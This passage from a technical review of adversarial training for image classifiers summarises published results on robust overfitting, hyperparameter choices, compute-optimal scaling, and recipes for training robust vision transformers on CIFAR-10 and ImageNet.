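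Other common remedies for overfitting worked less well. The table gives robust accuracy for the same network, with the best setting that Rice and colleagues found for each remedy:

| Remedy | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| ℓ2 penalty on the weights (weight decay) | 53.6% | 44.8% |
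| Cutout, which blanks out a patch of each image | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| 500,000 extra images with automatic labels | 59.8% | 52.9% |

Only the extra images raised peak robustness by more than half a point, and robustness in that run varied so much between epochs that choosing a checkpoint was still important. Wide ResNets of every width lost robustness late in training, so using a smaller network did not prevent the decline. The wider networks also reached higher peak robustness.

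Rice and colleagues tried four other learning-rate schedules: a linear decrease, a cosine curve, a cycle that rises and falls, and a series of small reductions over 500 epochs. All of them led to robust overfitting, and none reached as high a peak in robust accuracy as the abrupt drop at epoch 100. The learning rates mattered more than when the drop happened. Moving the drop to epoch 60, 70, 80 or 90 lowered the best robust accuracy by at most 0.7 points. Starting at a rate of 0.5 instead of 0.1 lowered it from 53.3% to 49.0%, and dropping only to 0.05 instead of 0.01 lowered it to 50.7%.

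Overfitting can also occur without the drop in learning rate. On SVHN, where training began at a rate of 0.01, robustness was already falling before the first reduction. *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (2022) likewise describes an overfitting phase in runs with a constant rate of 0.01. A low learning rate seems to let the network fit the details of individual training images, whether the rate starts low or falls later.

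### Why robustness declines while training still improves

Dong and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to "one-hot" labels, which assign a probability of 1 to the correct class and 0 to all the others. They argue that such labels are wrong for some adversarial examples. If a photograph of a cat already looks a little like a dog, a perturbation within ε may make it ambiguous, but the loss still penalises anything less than full confidence in "cat". The network can reach full confidence only by memorising the example. When Dong and colleagues added a penalty on overconfident predictions, most of the robust overfitting disappeared on several datasets and networks.

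Wei and colleagues focus on features that several classes share. A wheel feature, for example, raises the score for "truck" as well as for "car", so under a one-hot label it always adds a little loss. Early in training, when the loss is large, the feature helps more than it hurts. Later, the training loss can fall further only if the network stops using such features, even though they help on new images. In their PGD-AT run with the settings of Pang and colleagues, robustness and the use of shared features both peaked at epoch 108 of 200, shortly after the learning rate dropped. The decline was much milder at ε = 2/255 than at 8/255.

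Under both explanations, softer labels should help, and they do. In knowledge distillation, a network that has already been trained, called the teacher, supplies a probability for every class. Wei and colleagues found that training with these labels left little difference between the best and last checkpoints, either in robustness or in the use of shared features. This result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because the teacher's labels both reduce the pressure to be overconfident and show which classes resemble each other.

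### How weight averaging slows the decline

The moving average lags behind the current weights, so it can stay near peak robust accuracy for a while after they have passed it. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) found that the averaged model held its higher robust accuracy for about 25 epochs. Without averaging, the most robust checkpoint was easy to miss because it appeared only briefly, after the second learning-rate reduction.

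Averaging weights also resembles using an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several networks. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2020) explain in *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* that adversarially training a real ensemble takes several times the computation, and that it is unclear which model the attack should target. Attacking single members doesn't find the worst perturbations for the ensemble, but attacking the whole ensemble produces perturbations that are too weak for training each member. Averaging the weights from a single training run avoids both problems.

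*Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* also gives a theoretical argument for weight averaging. It derives an upper bound on the gap between training and test performance, and averaging halves that bound. The actual gap may be far below the bound, so averaging won't necessarily halve the overfitting in practice.

Weight averaging protects against overfitting only temporarily. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained a 28-layer wide ResNet with TRADES for 400 epochs and cut the learning rate two thirds of the way through. After the cut, the averaged model also lost robustness, though more slowly than the unaveraged one. With their decay of τ = 0.999 and batch size of 512, weights from before the cut make up less than 1% of the average 50 epochs later, so the average by then consists almost entirely of overfitted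 weights.

They reasoned that averaging should help most when the individual checkpoints stay equally robust, and used data augmentation to test this. Without averaging, mixup prevented the decline but peaked lower than ordinary cropping. With averaging, the mixup model kept improving and ended above the cropping model. They also tested CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another. With averaging, and under a combination of AutoAttack and another strong attack, CutMix beat cropping by 3.06 points and mixup beat it by 0.91.

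Earlier teams, including Rice and colleagues, had tested augmentation without averaging, which explains why they concluded that it was useless in adversarial training. Rebuffi and colleagues also report that the checkpoints in a run with augmentation have similar total accuracy but make different mistakes, which is what makes an ensemble useful.

### Weight decay

Pang and colleagues provide the most complete record of how the remaining settings affect robustness, changing them one at a time. Their baseline is PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, trained for 110 epochs with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.1 until epoch 100. They always used early stopping, keeping the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy, so their results already exclude much of the damage from overfitting late in training.

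Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero at each update:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(\nabla_\theta L + \lambda\theta)$$

where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. The usual optimiser also has momentum, meaning that it keeps adding a fraction of its earlier steps. With a typical momentum of 0.9, each pull has about ten times its immediate effect. If the loss had no gradient at all, the weights would shrink by about 18% per epoch with λ = 5×10⁻⁴ and by about 4% with 1×10⁻⁴.

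Both values, and 2×10⁻⁴, were common in the 21 methods that Pang and colleagues surveyed, and few papers highlighted the choice. The next table compares Pang's results for a 34-layer wide ResNet (WRN-34-10) with Gowal's for a 28-layer one (WRN-28-10). Pang and colleagues evaluated with AutoAttack, and Gowal and colleagues used the same combination of strong attacks as Rebuffi's team.

| λ | Pang: clean | Pang: robust | Gowal: clean | Gowal: robust |
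|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 78.69% | 45.74% |
| 5×10⁻⁵ | – | – | 84.95% | 49.34% |
| 1×10⁻⁴ | 85.87% | 46.43% | 85.04% | 50.72% |
| 2×10⁻⁴ | 86.14% | 48.72% | – | – |
| 5×10⁻⁴ | 86.07% | 52.19% | 84.85% | 50.80% |
| 1×10⁻³ | – | – | 85.16% | 50.44% |
| 5×10⁻³ | – | – | 79.47% | 47.61% |

Raising the weight decay from 1×10⁻⁴ to 5×10⁻⁴ added 5.8 points of robust accuracy and only 0.2 points of clean accuracy in Pang's runs, but it added just 0.1 points of robust accuracy in Gowal's. Both groups used a batch size of 128, began with a learning rate of 0.1 and first reduced it at epoch 100. The networks differ in depth, and Gowal and colleagues kept the better of two runs for each setting, but neither difference obviously accounts for a gap of more than five points. Gowal and colleagues take Pang's study as a hint that finer tuning of the weight decay might help, but they don't explain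 why the results differ. Both sets of results support 5×10⁻⁴ as a safe choice, though how much robust accuracy a project loses with 1×10⁻⁴ is uncertain.

Researchers only partly understand why weight decay matters so much more for robustness than for clean accuracy. Pang and colleagues observed that networks with a smaller weight decay λ learned faster at first and began to overfit earlier. To check whether early overfitting fully explained their lower robustness, they lowered the learning rate in these runs at epoch 40, just before robustness began to fall. These networks reached the same clean accuracy as the one with λ = 5×10⁻⁴ but were still less robust. Plots of a few test images suggest that the larger λ leaves more distance between an image and the decision boundary, which makes it harder for an attack to push a correctly classified image across.

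Dong and colleagues found that weight decay, data augmentation and dropout (switching off random units during training) did little to stop TRADES from memorising its training set, even with random labels. Weight decay therefore does not seem to work by preventing memorisation.

The effect was also smaller in short runs. When Pang and colleagues trained the same wide ResNet, raising λ from 2×10⁻⁴ to 5×10⁻⁴ added 1.1 points under AutoAttack with FGSM for 15 epochs and 1.4 points with Free training for 24 epochs, compared with 3.5 for PGD-AT over 110 epochs. This may be because short runs have less time to overfit.

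### Batch size and learning rate

The batch size sets how many images contribute to each update. With a fixed number of epochs, a larger batch means fewer updates. A common correction, the linear scaling rule, multiplies the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size. Pang and colleagues measured accuracy under PGD-10 with and without this correction:

| Batch size | ResNet-18, rate 0.1 | ResNet-18, scaled rate | WRN-34-10, rate 0.1 | WRN-34-10, scaled rate |
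|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 51.31% | 52.48% | 54.69% | 54.86% |
| 128 | 53.58% | 53.58% | 56.60% | 56.60% |
| 256 | 52.20% | 52.52% | 52.90% | 56.09% |
| 512 | 50.69% | 53.36% | 50.17% | 55.49% |

Raising the batch size to 512 without changing the learning rate lowered robust accuracy by 2.9 points on ResNet-18 and 6.4 points on the wide ResNet. Scaling the learning rate recovered most of the lost accuracy. Measuring only clean accuracy would miss this drop, because clean accuracy was slightly higher with the larger batch on both networks.

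Much of the effect of batch size could come from a change in effective weight decay. Each update shrinks the weights in proportion to the learning rate η times the weight decay coefficient λ, so fewer updates per epoch mean less total shrinkage. Raising the batch size from 128 to 512 at the same learning rate cuts the number of updates to a quarter, which weakens the decay as much as lowering λ from 5×10⁻⁴ to 1.25×10⁻⁴ would. At a batch size of 128, the wide ResNet scored 49.45% under PGD-10 with λ = 1×10⁻⁴ and 52.08% with 2×10⁻⁴. Linear interpolation gives 50.1% for 1.25×10⁻⁴, and the measured accuracy at a batch size of 512 is 50.17%. For a batch size of 256, the same calculation gives 52.8%, and the measured accuracy is 52.90%.

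The match may be partly luck, because larger batches also make the gradient less noisy and give the network fewer updates per epoch. A run with a batch size of 512, a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 2×10⁻³ would test the explanation. If it is right, robustness should return without any change to the learning rate. Gowal's results are compatible with this explanation. In that setup, where λ hardly mattered between 1×10⁻⁴ and 1×10⁻³, doubling the batch size to 256 at the same learning rate also made almost no difference (50.80% and 50.74%).

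### Optimiser

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum is the standard optimiser for adversarial training of image classifiers. Adam, which is more popular in other areas of deep learning, divides the step for each weight by a running estimate of its gradient's size. In Pang's tests, replacing SGD with Adam lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 48.51% to 44.04% on ResNet-18 and from 52.19% to 46.52% on the wide ResNet. AdamW, a variant that applies weight decay separately from the gradient, did worse, at 42.39% and 45.79%. Variants of SGD stayed within about half a percentage point of the baseline.

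This comparison is unfair to Adam. Pang and colleagues report only one starting learning rate for it, 0.0001, whereas other groups had spent years tuning SGD. Weight decay may again have affected the results. In the usual PyTorch version of AdamW, each update shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ, the learning rate times the weight decay coefficient. If λ stayed at the baseline value of 5×10⁻⁴, the shrinkage over 100 epochs would total about 0.2%, so the network would have trained with practically no weight decay. The experiment is a good reason not to switch optimisers without retuning the other settings, but a tuned Adam might come much closer to SGD.

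### Label smoothing

Label smoothing moves a small share γ of the target probability from the correct class to all K classes equally:

$$\tilde{y}_k = (1-\gamma)\,y_k + \frac{\gamma}{K}$$

With γ = 0.2 and ten classes, the correct class has a target of 0.82 and every other class 0.02. These softer targets should help if overconfidence on ambiguous examples causes robust overfitting, and Pang and colleagues did find a small gain. On ResNet-18, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 48.51% to 49.24% at the best setting, γ = 0.3. On the wide ResNet, it rose from 52.19% to 53.00% at the best setting, γ = 0.2.

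Stronger smoothing can make a model look more robust than it is. With γ = 0.4, ResNet-18's accuracy under a 1,000-step PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss rose by 0.7 points, but it fell by 0.1 points when the same attack used an objective that compares the correct class's score with the highest other score. This may be mild gradient masking, so a gain that appears under only one kind of attack may not be real.

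Gowal and colleagues found no clear trend across five values of γ, with results between 50.26% and 51.25% against a baseline of 50.80%. Uniform smoothing also does far less than distillation, for which Wei and colleagues quote an improvement from 41% to 48% on CIFAR-10. One reason, on their account, is that smoothing gives "truck" and "frog" the same small probability in a picture of a car, so it does not specifically reward the wheel feature that cars and trucks share.

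### Batch normalisation and activation functions

Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network using their mean and variance. In train mode, the layer computes these from the current batch and also updates their running averages. In evaluation mode, normally used at test time, it uses the running averages instead. An attack during training can run in either mode.

In train mode, every intermediate attack step contributes to the running average. With ten steps, most of the images that contribute are only partly perturbed, so the stored values match neither clean images nor finished adversarial examples. Pang and colleagues compared the modes on six architectures. Evaluation mode raised clean accuracy on all six by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed AutoAttack accuracy by −0.3 to +0.2 points. They recommend evaluation mode because it keeps the intermediate attack steps out of the running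 average.

The activation function turns the input of each unit into its output. ReLU, the usual choice, has a corner at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Softplus, log(1 + eˣ), has nearly the same shape without the corner. A smooth slope should give the attack more reliable gradients during training, which should help it find harder examples.

Softplus helped most clearly in a small network. With TRADES training, it raised ResNet-18's AutoAttack accuracy from 48.96% to 50.35%, but the wide ResNet gained only 0.1 points. With PGD-AT, Softplus raised the wide ResNet's accuracy by 0.5 points under AutoAttack and lowered it by 0.2 points under PGD-10.

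Smoothness alone does not predict which activation function works. In Gowal's tests, another smooth function, SiLU, improved on ReLU by 0.6 points, but Softplus was slightly worse than ReLU and ELU was 1.6 points worse. Pang's comparison used a tenth of the usual weight decay for four of the weaker functions, including ELU and tanh, because the usual value made them much worse. Weak regularisation may therefore partly explain their low scores.

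### The settings ranked, and why their effects do not add up

The table lists the change from Pang's baseline in percentage points. Robust accuracy is under AutoAttack unless the row or cell says otherwise.

| Change from the baseline | Robust, ResNet-18 | Robust, WRN-34-10 | Clean, ResNet-18 | Clean, WRN-34-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size 512, same learning rate (PGD-10) | −2.9 | −6.4 | +0.9 | +0.2 |
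| Weight decay of 1×10⁻⁴ | – | −5.8 | – | −0.2 |
| Adam instead of SGD | −4.5 | −5.7 | +0.7 | −5.1 |
| Batch size 512, scaled learning rate (PGD-10) | −0.2 | −1.1 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Label smoothing, best value | +0.7 | +0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Softplus instead of ReLU | +0.7 (PGD-10) | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| Evaluation mode during the attack | +0.2 | −0.3 | +1.0 | +1.3 |

The choice of checkpoint would rank first, since Rice and colleagues lost 8.2 points on CIFAR-10 by keeping the last one. Warm-up changed AutoAttack accuracy by at most half a point, so it belongs at the bottom of the ranking.

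The three large effects are all drops in robust accuracy from changing the baseline settings, and all three may involve too little weight decay. The possible gains are below one point and hard to distinguish from chance. Gowal and colleagues trained their baseline ten times, and its robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.23 points. If Pang's runs vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.33 points, so a gain of half a point could easily be noise.

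Small gains also shrink when a project combines them. For the wide ResNet, adding up the separate effects gives these predictions:

| Combination | Sum of separate effects | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Softplus, smoothing of 0.1 | +1.06 | +0.82 |
| Softplus, smoothing of 0.2 | +1.32 | +0.72 |
| Softplus, smoothing of 0.1, evaluation mode | +0.80 | +0.02 |
| Softplus, smoothing of 0.2, evaluation mode | +1.06 | −0.09 |

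With all three changes, the network was no more robust than the baseline. On the larger WRN-34-20, the best combination gained 0.4 points, while raising the weight decay from 1×10⁻⁴ to 5×10⁻⁴ gained 5.7. One plausible reason the gains don't add up is that label smoothing and Softplus both smooth the loss around an image, so the second has less left to improve. Chance must also play a part, because each combination was trained in a separate run and results vary between runs.

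### Newer datasets, networks and attacks

Pang and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not hold beyond CIFAR-10, but their settings have become a common default. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) follows their 110-epoch schedule with SGD, a batch size of 128 and a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴, but switches to 200 epochs to match the leading methods it compares against. *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data* (2025) uses the same weight decay on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet, with a cosine schedule and early stopping on held-out images. These papers show that the defaults work well enough on other data to support new research, but because they keep the settings fixed, they don't show whether the settings rank the same way there.

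Weaker weight decay can be better against a different kind of attack. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) treats hyperparameter tuning as a defence against attackers who cannot see the network's gradients. In a transfer attack, they prepare adversarial examples on another model, while in a query-based attack they repeatedly submit altered inputs and observe the outputs. For a single network, accuracy under the transfer attack was 41% with a weight decay of 4×10⁻⁶ and 0% with 5×10⁻⁴. Accuracy under the query-based attack varied much less, between 23% and 34% for all values up to 4×10⁻³.

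The search recommended a weight decay of about 2×10⁻⁵, roughly 24 times smaller than Pang's 5×10⁻⁴. Its networks reached clean accuracies of up to 95% and failed completely under transfer attacks, which is typical without adversarial training, so the result does not contradict Pang's finding for PGD-AT. It does mean that 5×10⁻⁴ is not a generally robust setting that carries over to ordinary training.

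## How should a fixed compute budget be spent?

Weight decay and label smoothing take no extra computation, so a project can set them well on any compute budget. Attack steps, epochs, network size and image resolution compete for the same computation, and even leading research teams have divided it inefficiently. For example, one record-setting CIFAR-10 classifier from 2023 was about three times the best size for its compute budget.

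### The cost as a product

The forward pass is a convenient unit of cost. An attack step takes about two units, because it needs gradients only for the pixels, and a weight update takes three. The cost of PGD-AT is therefore roughly

$$C \approx c\,N\,D\,(2K+3)$$

- N is the number of parameters in the network.
- D is the number of images that the network trains on, counting repeats. It equals the size of the training set times the number of epochs.
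- K is the number of attack steps.
- c is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) per parameter in one forward pass on one image. It grows with the number of pixels.

The factor in brackets is 5 for single-step training, 7 for two steps and 23 for ten. With the same compute, going from ten steps to two would allow training on 3.3 times as many images or with a network 3.3 times as large. Ten-step TRADES, which also processes the clean images, takes 27 units. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that this is nine times the compute of ordinary training.

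For wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, they found that C ≈ 7822ND fits all their runs to within 1%. Dividing by 27 gives c ≈ 290, which is close to the value expected from the architecture. The networks have three stages, which process the image on grids of 32 by 32, 16 by 16 and 8 by 8 positions and hold parameters in a ratio of about 1:4:16. An average weight therefore acts at about 146 positions, with one multiplication and one addition at each, for a total of about 292 operations.

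### A scaling law for robust classifiers

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts the loss from the size of the network and its training set. Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight wide ResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. They used ten-step TRADES at ε = 8/255 and showed nearly every image only once. The images came from generators of different quality, measured by the Fréchet inception distance F, which is lower when synthetic images resemble real ones more closely. It ranged from 1.65 to 35.5. With their fitted constants, the loss on attacked test images is

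$$L \approx \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. The third remains however large both become.

The loss is lowest when the network size N grows as C^0.48 and the number of images D as C^0.52, where C is the compute budget. With 100 times as much compute, the network should therefore be about 9 times as large and trained on about 11 times as many images. Poor synthetic images shift the balance towards larger networks. With the worst generator, a simpler fitting method gave exponents of 0.73 for network size and 0.27 for data.

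The 2023 record model, a WRN-70-16, had 267 million parameters and trained for 2,000 epochs, or 100 million images. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute budget to train a much smaller network, a WRN-82-8. Keeping ND constant gives 338 million images for the smaller network. The next table compares the two, using the formula with F = 1.65.

| | 2023 record model | Smaller network |
|---|---|---|
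| Parameters | 267 million | 79 million |
| Training images | 100 million | 338 million |
| Training FLOPs | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 2.1 × 10²⁰ |
| Loss from limited network size | 0.064 | 0.085 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.109 | 0.082 |
| Remaining loss | 0.561 | 0.561 |
| Predicted total | 0.733 | 0.728 |
| Measured accuracy under AutoAttack | 70.69% | 71.59% |

The smaller network also needs less than a third of the computation per prediction. The predicted difference in loss corresponds to only about 0.4 points of robust accuracy, less than half of the measured gain. Chance and more varied synthetic images could both have contributed to the rest.

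Loss changes little near the best allocation. The optimal model size for this compute budget, calculated from the constants, is about 90 million parameters, but a model three times that size wasted only about a fifth of its compute. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a network half the optimal size needs about 10% more compute to reach the same loss. A project that will run its classifier many times should therefore choose a network somewhat smaller than the optimum.

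The formula is less reliable for small networks. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted it without runs that had fewer than 100 million parameters and more than 10 million good synthetic images, because small networks learned less from the extra images than the formula predicts. The 79-million-parameter network in the table falls in this region. Including the omitted runs hardly changed the constants, so the formula may still overestimate small networks' performance. It also assumes fresh images and ten attack steps, so a project can't use it to decide whether to train longer on the 50,000 real images or to use an attack that needs less compute.

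### How high can robust accuracy go?

Under the same formula, ten times as much compute would add about three points to the robust accuracy of a well-allocated run at the 2023 level. The largest run, in which Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WRN-94-16 with 366 million parameters on 500 million images, is consistent with this. It used about seven times the compute of the 2023 model and reached 73.71%, three points higher.

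With unlimited compute, the ceiling would be about 90% if synthetic images were as good as real ones. With the best generator in the study, it would be about 84%. Reaching human performance on this task would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs, by the paper's estimate.

To check whether people could do better, three members of the team and GPT-4 also labelled the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network. The team judged 727 invalid because the perturbation had made the object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. Average human accuracy was 90.46%, assuming that people would label all the other test images correctly. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

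The two 90% figures may agree by coincidence. One is an extrapolation over many orders of magnitude, and the other depends on three raters and on images made to fool one network. The ceiling also depends on the formula fitted. Bartoldson and colleagues tried a simpler curve without a fixed remainder, and for one of the better generators it predicted a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ FLOPs, which is below the lower limit of 0.55–0.56 in the other two fits for the same generator.

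The highest published accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 appears to be the 74.97% under AutoAttack reported in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025), although newer results may have overtaken it by October 2026. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to every other, whereas a convolutional network slides small filters across the image. The paper claims a 3.9-point improvement over the previous best, but it compares against an entry at 71.07%. The lead over Bartoldson's network is 1.3 points.

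Wu and colleagues also report how fast each network trained on a cluster of Google's AI chips, so the training times below follow from the number of epochs:

| Network | Epochs | Hours | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 2.6 | 71.31% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 7.9 | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2, the larger network | 2,000 | 8.5 | 72.17% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 42.7 | 74.97% |

With about eight hours of training, the smaller network did 0.35 points better. A difference this small between two runs could be noise, but it fits the finding that a wide range of allocations works almost equally well.

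### Network size, epochs or attack steps?

On ImageNet, at the usual ε of 4/255, a larger network can be worth much more than longer training. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained versions of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, in three sizes: T (29 million parameters), S (50 million) and B (89 million). The table shows how much each change added under AutoAttack, with the extra compute calculated from the cost formula:

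| Change | Compute | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| One attack step to two, size T, 50 epochs | × 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Two steps to three, size T, 300 epochs | × 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Two steps to three, size B, 250 epochs | × 1.3 | 0.1 |
| 50 epochs to 300, size T | × 6 | 2.0 |
| 50 epochs to 250, size B | × 5 | 1.8 |
| Size T to size S, 50 epochs | × 1.9 | 4.9 |
| Size T to size B, 50 epochs | × 3.5 | 6.9 |

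Size B reached 54.4% after 50 epochs of adversarial training, while size T reached 49.5% after 300 epochs, which took 1.7 times as much compute. Singh and colleagues had first trained these modified networks on clean images for 100 epochs. Including that clean training, the larger network, size B, still used slightly less compute in total.

The CIFAR-10 example favours a smaller network and more data, but the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet runs started from different ratios of training images to parameters. The best allocation on CIFAR-10 trains a network on about three images per parameter, compared with 0.4 for the 2023 record model. Size T on ImageNet had already trained on 13 images per parameter after 300 epochs, though many of those images were repeats. The best ratio for one dataset and architecture doesn't determine the best ratio for another, but it can show when a run is at one extreme.

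Two attack steps are a reasonable default for ImageNet on these numbers. A third step makes sense for a small network that will train for a long time anyway. On CIFAR-10, where researchers usually take ten steps at twice the ε, no comparable study has varied the number of steps together with network size and data.

### Cheaper attacks early in training

A training run doesn't need the same attack from start to finish. In *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020) saved the weights of a wide ResNet at different points in adversarial training, made adversarial examples against each saved version, and tested the final network on them. Examples from the early epochs were only slightly harder for the final network to classify than clean images. The examples became much harder at the first drop in the learning rate, and the weights changed little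 after that.

Gupta and colleagues therefore trained on clean images first and switched to PGD-10 later. Their code switches when the training loss for an epoch is within a set percentage of its recent average. This adds two settings, which they tuned by hand.

| CIFAR-10 network and stopping rule | Hours, PGD from the start → delayed | Accuracy under PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, 155 epochs | 14.7 → 7.8 | 48.5% → 49.7% |
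| WRN-28-10, stopped early | 10.9 → 4.1 | 49.2% → 53.6% |
| ResNet-50, 155 epochs | 6.8 → 3.7 | 41.0% → 41.1% |
| ResNet-50, stopped early | 5.0 → 1.8 | 42.3% → 41.6% |
| ResNet-18, 155 epochs | 2.5 → 1.6 | 37.0% → 40.4% |
| ResNet-18, stopped early | 1.9 → 0.9 | 40.6% → 41.1% |

The paper's claimed speed-up of up to 2.5 times holds only with early stopping. The times for ordinary and adversarial training imply that the wide ResNet switched from ordinary to adversarial training at about epoch 86. In the full run, ordinary training therefore replaces 86 of 155 adversarial epochs and makes training 1.9 times as fast. With early stopping, the delayed and fully adversarial runs both ended at about epoch 115, so the delayed run needed only about 30 adversarial epochs. On a schedule roughly half as long, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times, so a project that has already shortened its schedule has less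 to gain.

The accuracy figures are harder to rely on because the baselines were weak. Gupta and colleagues' ResNet-18 scored 37–41% under PGD-10, while Pang and colleagues reached 53.6% with the same architecture and well-chosen settings. Changes that help an undertrained model may not help a well-trained one. Gupta and colleagues' early-stopping rule also used the loss on the test images, and they tested with versions of PGD rather than AutoAttack.

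### Stopping the attack on some images

Training can also save computation by taking fewer attack steps on images that the network already misclassifies. In a 2020 method by Zhang and colleagues, PGD stops a set number of steps after the network first misclassifies the image, and that number rises during training. Images near the decision boundary then need only a few steps. Since GPUs process images in batches, this saves time only if the code removes finished images from the batch.

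Pang and colleagues tested three schedules for this method on ResNet-18:

| Accuracy | Full attack | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.52% | 85.67–86.56% |
| Under PGD-10 | 53.58% | 52.65–53.22% |
| Under AutoAttack | 48.51% | 45.96–46.60% |

The method seems to add three or four points of clean accuracy with almost no loss of robustness under PGD-10, but robustness drops by 1.9 to 2.6 points under AutoAttack. This may still be a good trade for a project that cares about clean accuracy.

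This result also makes the missing AutoAttack scores for delayed training more important, since PGD-10 could have missed a similar loss there. Any such loss would probably be smaller, because a delayed run trains against the full attack in its final epochs, when the weights settle, while Zhang's method weakens the attack on many images until the end. Raising ε gradually over the first 20 epochs, which also weakens early attacks, hardly changed Pang's AutoAttack results. Testing delayed training with AutoAttack from a strong baseline would take little compute and would show how large the loss is, if there is one.

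### Starting from pretrained weights

Delayed training spends part of the project's compute budget on clean epochs. Many networks can be downloaded with weights already trained on clean images, which can provide the clean phase without using any of that budget. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (Mo, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared random and pretrained starting weights for a ViT-B on CIFAR-10. From random weights, the network underfitted and was robust on only about 30% of its training images. Pretraining on clean ImageNet images raised robust accuracy on the test set by about 16 points on average. Pretraining on a dataset of 14 million images, more than ten times as large, gave no further improvement.

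Singh and colleagues found gains of 4.5 to 9.9 points on ImageNet from starting with pretrained networks, even though those networks had been pretrained only on the ImageNet training set. The benefit therefore comes at least partly from giving the optimiser an easier starting point, which is consistent with the early failures described for adversarial training from random weights.

Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, warn that a fully trained clean network is a bad starting point. The learning rate probably explains the disagreement. When Gupta and colleagues switched to adversarial training late, the rate had already dropped, so the network could no longer change enough to become robust. Mo and colleagues began adversarial training at a fresh rate of 0.1, and Singh and colleagues used a new warm-up and decay. This suggests restarting the learning-rate schedule when starting from clean weights.

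Training at a larger ε can also start from a network that is already robust at a smaller one. Singh and colleagues took networks trained at 4/255 and continued training them for 25 epochs at 8/255. Their size B network reached 33.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 28.7% for a 104-million-parameter transformer that another team trained from scratch at 8/255.

### Making transformers and ImageNet runs stable

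Adversarial training on ImageNet once required a large cluster. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), which describes the first use of PGD training at ImageNet scale, reports using 53 machines, three of them spares. Fewer attack steps and faster hardware have since reduced the resources needed, but transformers introduced a new problem, as some fail to learn at all.

Mo and colleagues traced this to exploding gradients at the very beginning of training, which gradient clipping prevents. If the gradient vector is longer than a limit, here 1, clipping scales it down to that length without changing its direction. The extra computation is negligible. ViT-B and DeiT-S, another transformer, stayed at 10% on CIFAR-10 without clipping but reached 48.3% and 47.3% under AutoAttack with it. Swin-B, a transformer that relates patches mainly within local windows, learned either way and gained only 0.4 points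 from clipping. Clipping made almost no difference for convolutional networks.

Strong data augmentation is the second common cause of failure. Ordinary training of transformers depends on mixup, CutMix and RandAugment, which applies random changes such as rotation and colour shifts. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) found that this standard recipe gave very poor results in adversarial training. It kept augmentation simple, raised ε gradually and used a large weight decay. Bai and colleagues had instead started with weak augmentation and strengthened it during training.

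Singh and colleagues started from pretrained weights, which let them use strong augmentation from the first epoch. The augmentation added about five points for ConvNeXt, which had failed to train with it from random weights. ViT-S showed no clear gain after 50 epochs but improved by more than four points when training continued to 300. In a CIFAR-10 test with only simple augmentation, Mo and colleagues found no benefit from training for 80 epochs instead of 40. Without varied images, robust overfitting seems to cancel the gain from longer training.

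Replacing the first layer also helps and adds almost no compute. A ViT normally cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and converts each one in a single step. Singh and colleagues replaced this step with four small convolutional layers, which raised the robust accuracy of ViT-S from 44.0% to 48.1% in the final recipe. The same change made ConvNeXt much more robust to other kinds of perturbation, but its robust accuracy at the trained ε changed by less than one point.

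The best optimiser depends on the rest of the training recipe. With pretrained weights and 40 epochs, Mo and colleagues got better results from SGD than from AdamW (49.1% against 46.8% at best for ViT-B), and Swin-B stayed at chance level with AdamW under one of the two schedules. When Wu and colleagues trained ViT-B/2 for 2,000 epochs with synthetic data, it reached only 75.1% clean accuracy with SGD but 94.4% with Lion, which uses only the signs of its averaged gradients. They had copied the SGD learning rate from a wide ResNet, so SGD might have done well with better tuning.

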